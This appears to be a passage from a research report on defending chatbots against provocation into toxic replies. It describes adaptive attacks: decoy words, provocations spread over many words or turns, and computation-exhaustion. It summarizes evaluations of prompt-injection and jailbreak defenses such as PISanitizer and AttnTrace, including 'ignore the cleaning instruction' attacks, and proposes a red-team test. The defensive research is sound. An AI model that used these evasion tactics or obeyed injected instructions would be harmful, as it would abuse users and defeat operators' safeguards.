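LERG is more exposed, since it explains the attacker's own message. But its scores measure how much the probability of the insult changes when words are removed, and the defense acts on the same chatbot. A decoy word can get a high score only by making the insult more likely, so hiding it helps somewhat. If the insult remains likely, the gate may catch it on the next pass, and LERG can then search again for the right word. The protection is weaker when the defender traces replies with a proxy model, as Mehrabi and colleagues suggest for chatbots whose internals are hidden,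 because an attacker could look for words that trigger insults from the chatbot but have no effect on the proxy.

Attackers could also exploit the amount of computation the defense requires. Tuan and colleagues ran the chatbot about 1,000 times for each trace, so a message that takes ten rounds to repair would require about 10,000 runs plus ten new replies. Someone who sent many such messages could slow the service for everyone, even if none of them got an insult past the defense. Limiting the number of rounds would prevent this, but the chatbot would give more stock replies.

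### Spreading the provocation over many words

The attacker's best option against masking is probably a message in which no single word matters much. One way to write such a message is to repeat an insult in different words, such as "muppet" and "clown". A subtler way is to use many words that each have a small effect.

Suppose that ten words in a message each multiply the probability of "idiot" by about 1.45 and together raise it from 0.01 to 0.40. LERG gives each word a score of only 0.37, so a harmless word such as "neighbor" could score higher than any of them, as with repeated insults. Masking one of the ten lowers the probability of the insult to 0.28. If a gate then catches 65% of insults, about 12% of the replies it accepts would still contain one. The defense has to mask six of the words to get the probability below 0.05, which leaves little of the message for the chatbot to answer.

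A provocation that needs all ten words is much easier to deal with, because hiding any one of them stops it. The more independently a message's words work, the harder it is to repair, so a test would need to include provocations of both kinds.

The mildest of Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks suggests that a message can provoke a toxic reply without containing a rude word. When UTSC-3 chose its messages with Toxic-bert alone, Perspective API scored none of them above 0.34, but at least one reply reached 0.73. The defense may well have handled such replies, but there were too few of them to tell.

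Research on prompt injection provides better evidence on scattered attacks. AttnTrace uses attention to trace a model's output to passages in a long document. In one test, malicious instructions were split into four pieces, each inserted at a random place. When AttnTrace picked five passages, it found between 77% and 87% of the malicious ones, depending on the collection of documents. Picking ten raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the passages it picked were then innocent. A 10,000-word document can easily lose five innocent passages, but a user's 12-word message would lose too much if five innocent words were removed.

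An attacker could also spread the provocation over several turns, because LERG searches only the latest message. The defender could extend the search to the whole conversation, but then some of the highest-scoring words might come from the chatbot's own earlier replies, and hiding those could make the chatbot contradict itself. Mehrabi and colleagues' automatic attacks all came in a single message on the third turn, so they provide no evidence about provocations spread over several turns.

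### Adaptive tests of related defenses

Developers of several related defenses have tested them against adaptive attacks, though not on toxic conversation. Hu and colleagues adapted two existing jailbreak attacks to test Token Highlighter, which shrinks the embeddings of words that make a model more likely to agree to a request. In the first attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the defense and uses the model's gradients to optimize a string of tokens. This raised attack success by 0.10 on Vicuna and 0.02 on LLaMA-2. The second attack uses another language model to rewrite the request, and it raised attack success by 0.04 and 0.01, respectively.

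Hu and colleagues call these increases minor, but 0.10 on Vicuna isn't negligible when Token Highlighter's average attack success on that model was only 0.142. The gradient attack may also have had a small effect because it was poorly suited to this defense. Token Highlighter shrinks a fixed share of the tokens, so a tiny change to the message can suddenly change which ones it selects. Gradient-based search works badly with such sudden changes, and a different kind of search might have done better.

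Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer more thoroughly, using six adaptive attacks on 100 question-answering tasks. PISanitizer tells a helper model to obey any instruction in a document, then deletes the text that attracts the model's attention.

| How the attacker adapted | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Put the instruction in three places | 82% | 4% |
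| Told the helper model to do nothing | 40% | 3% |
| Told the model to ignore the cleaning instruction | 39% | 0% |
| Put filler between the words | 35% | 3% |
| Optimized for success and low attention | 62% | 0% |
| Optimized only for low attention | 62% | 4% |

Most of these attacks were weak even without a defense. An ordinary optimized attack on the same tasks succeeded 96% of the time, so trying to hide the attack seems to have made it much less effective. Geng and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is built into the method, because an instruction that a model readily obeys will also attract the helper model's attention. They also report that optimizing for both goals at once was difficult, so a better optimizer might find attacks that theirs could not. Four successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 10%.

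The dilemma applies only partly to toxic conversation. If one word makes an insult much more likely, LERG will give that word a high score, so a strong single-word trigger is easy to find. But while an injected instruction has to make the model do one specific thing, someone who wants a chatbot to be abusive can accept any insult on any subject, and so has far more room to spread the provocation across many words.

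AttnTrace tested its method against malicious passages optimized to produce the attacker's answer while drawing little attention. The defender read attention from only one layer, which made the attack easier because the attacker had to reduce attention only there. When the optimization pursued both goals, the passages succeeded at least 94% of the time, but the method found all the successful ones. Deleting what it found reduced attack success to 2%, the same as with no attack. Even after optimization, the malicious passages drew far more attention than ordinary text.

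Gradient Token Masking hides the image tokens that most affect the start of a reply. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knew the method could optimize an image so that the attack succeeds even with those tokens hidden. Because the defense hides a fixed 5% of the tokens, the obvious strategy to try is spreading the attack over more of them.

DARCY (2021) sets traps for attackers by planting features in a text classifier that look like ideal triggers to anyone searching for universal adversarial triggers. It then flags messages that activate those features. Peng and colleagues (2024) evaded it with triggers that its detector could not distinguish from ordinary text.

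The defenders ran the adaptive tests of Token Highlighter, PISanitizer and AttnTrace themselves. They know their methods best, but they have little reason to keep attacking after a few attempts fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The low attack success rates reported for the attribution methods are therefore best read as the results of limited attempts by defenders to break their own methods.

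### How to run a convincing test

A good test of the defense would use attackers with different knowledge and resources, since a defense that fails against expert attackers may still be useful against casual ones. The budgets below are suggestions, and setting them in advance matters more than the exact numbers.

| Attacker | What the attacker can see | Tries per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing by hand | A description of the defense and the replies that users get | 20 messages |
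| Software without inside access | The same | 1,000 messages |
| Software with a full copy of the system | Also every draft, toxicity score and attribution score | 10,000 messages |

People other than the developers should design the attacks, ideally with a reward for success. They would develop their methods on practice conversations and then attack 500 new ones. They should try to evade the gate, spread the provocation over many words, and spread it over several turns, trying each tactic separately and then all three together. For each successful attack, the testers would record whether the gate missed the draft, the defender masked the wrong word, or an insult got through despite a correct mask, so that the developers know what to fix.

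An attacker who can send many messages can get toxic replies by luck. In Si and colleagues' study, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 0.71% of polite messages, so an attacker who sent 1,000 polite messages to such a chatbot could expect about seven toxic replies. The attacker should therefore choose one final message for each conversation, and the test should count only a new reply to that message.

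Human raters should judge the final replies without knowing which defense produced them. The classifier that attackers need for their search can't be the judge, because a search through thousands of messages will find some replies that it wrongly calls toxic, and counting those would make the attack look stronger than it is. Toxic-bert can't be the judge either, since it is the gate. The raters should also say whether each reply answers the user's message, since a defense could otherwise pass by hiding everything the attacker wrote.

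The test needs at least five conditions:

- no defense
- the two-stage defense against the existing attacks
- the two-stage defense against the adaptive attacks
- drawing new replies without a mask, against attacks adapted to that defense
- masking a random word, also against attacks adapted to it

The last two would show whether attribution makes the attacker's job harder than simpler repairs do. All the defenses should use the same gate and the same limit on the number of replies.

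With 500 conversations per condition, the test would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in toxic replies from 5% to 10%. With the 100 that Mehrabi and colleagues used, the chance would be about 25%. If the adaptive attacker got a toxic reply in 15 of the 500 conversations, the testers could be fairly confident that the attacker's true success rate was below 5%.

The main expense would be computation for the attacker's search rather than human ratings. Five conditions with 500 replies each and three raters per reply make 7,500 ratings for each type of attacker. Mehrabi and colleagues paid $0.30 per rating task, which would come to $2,250 before fees if each task covered one reply. If attack software tried 1,000 messages in each of 500 conversations and the gate flagged a tenth of the drafts, the defense would need 50,000 traces, or about 50 million runs of the chatbot, even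 if every repair took only one round. That is feasible for a model as small as DialoGPT. For a large language model, the testers would need an attribution method that uses less computation or a lower limit on the attacker's messages.
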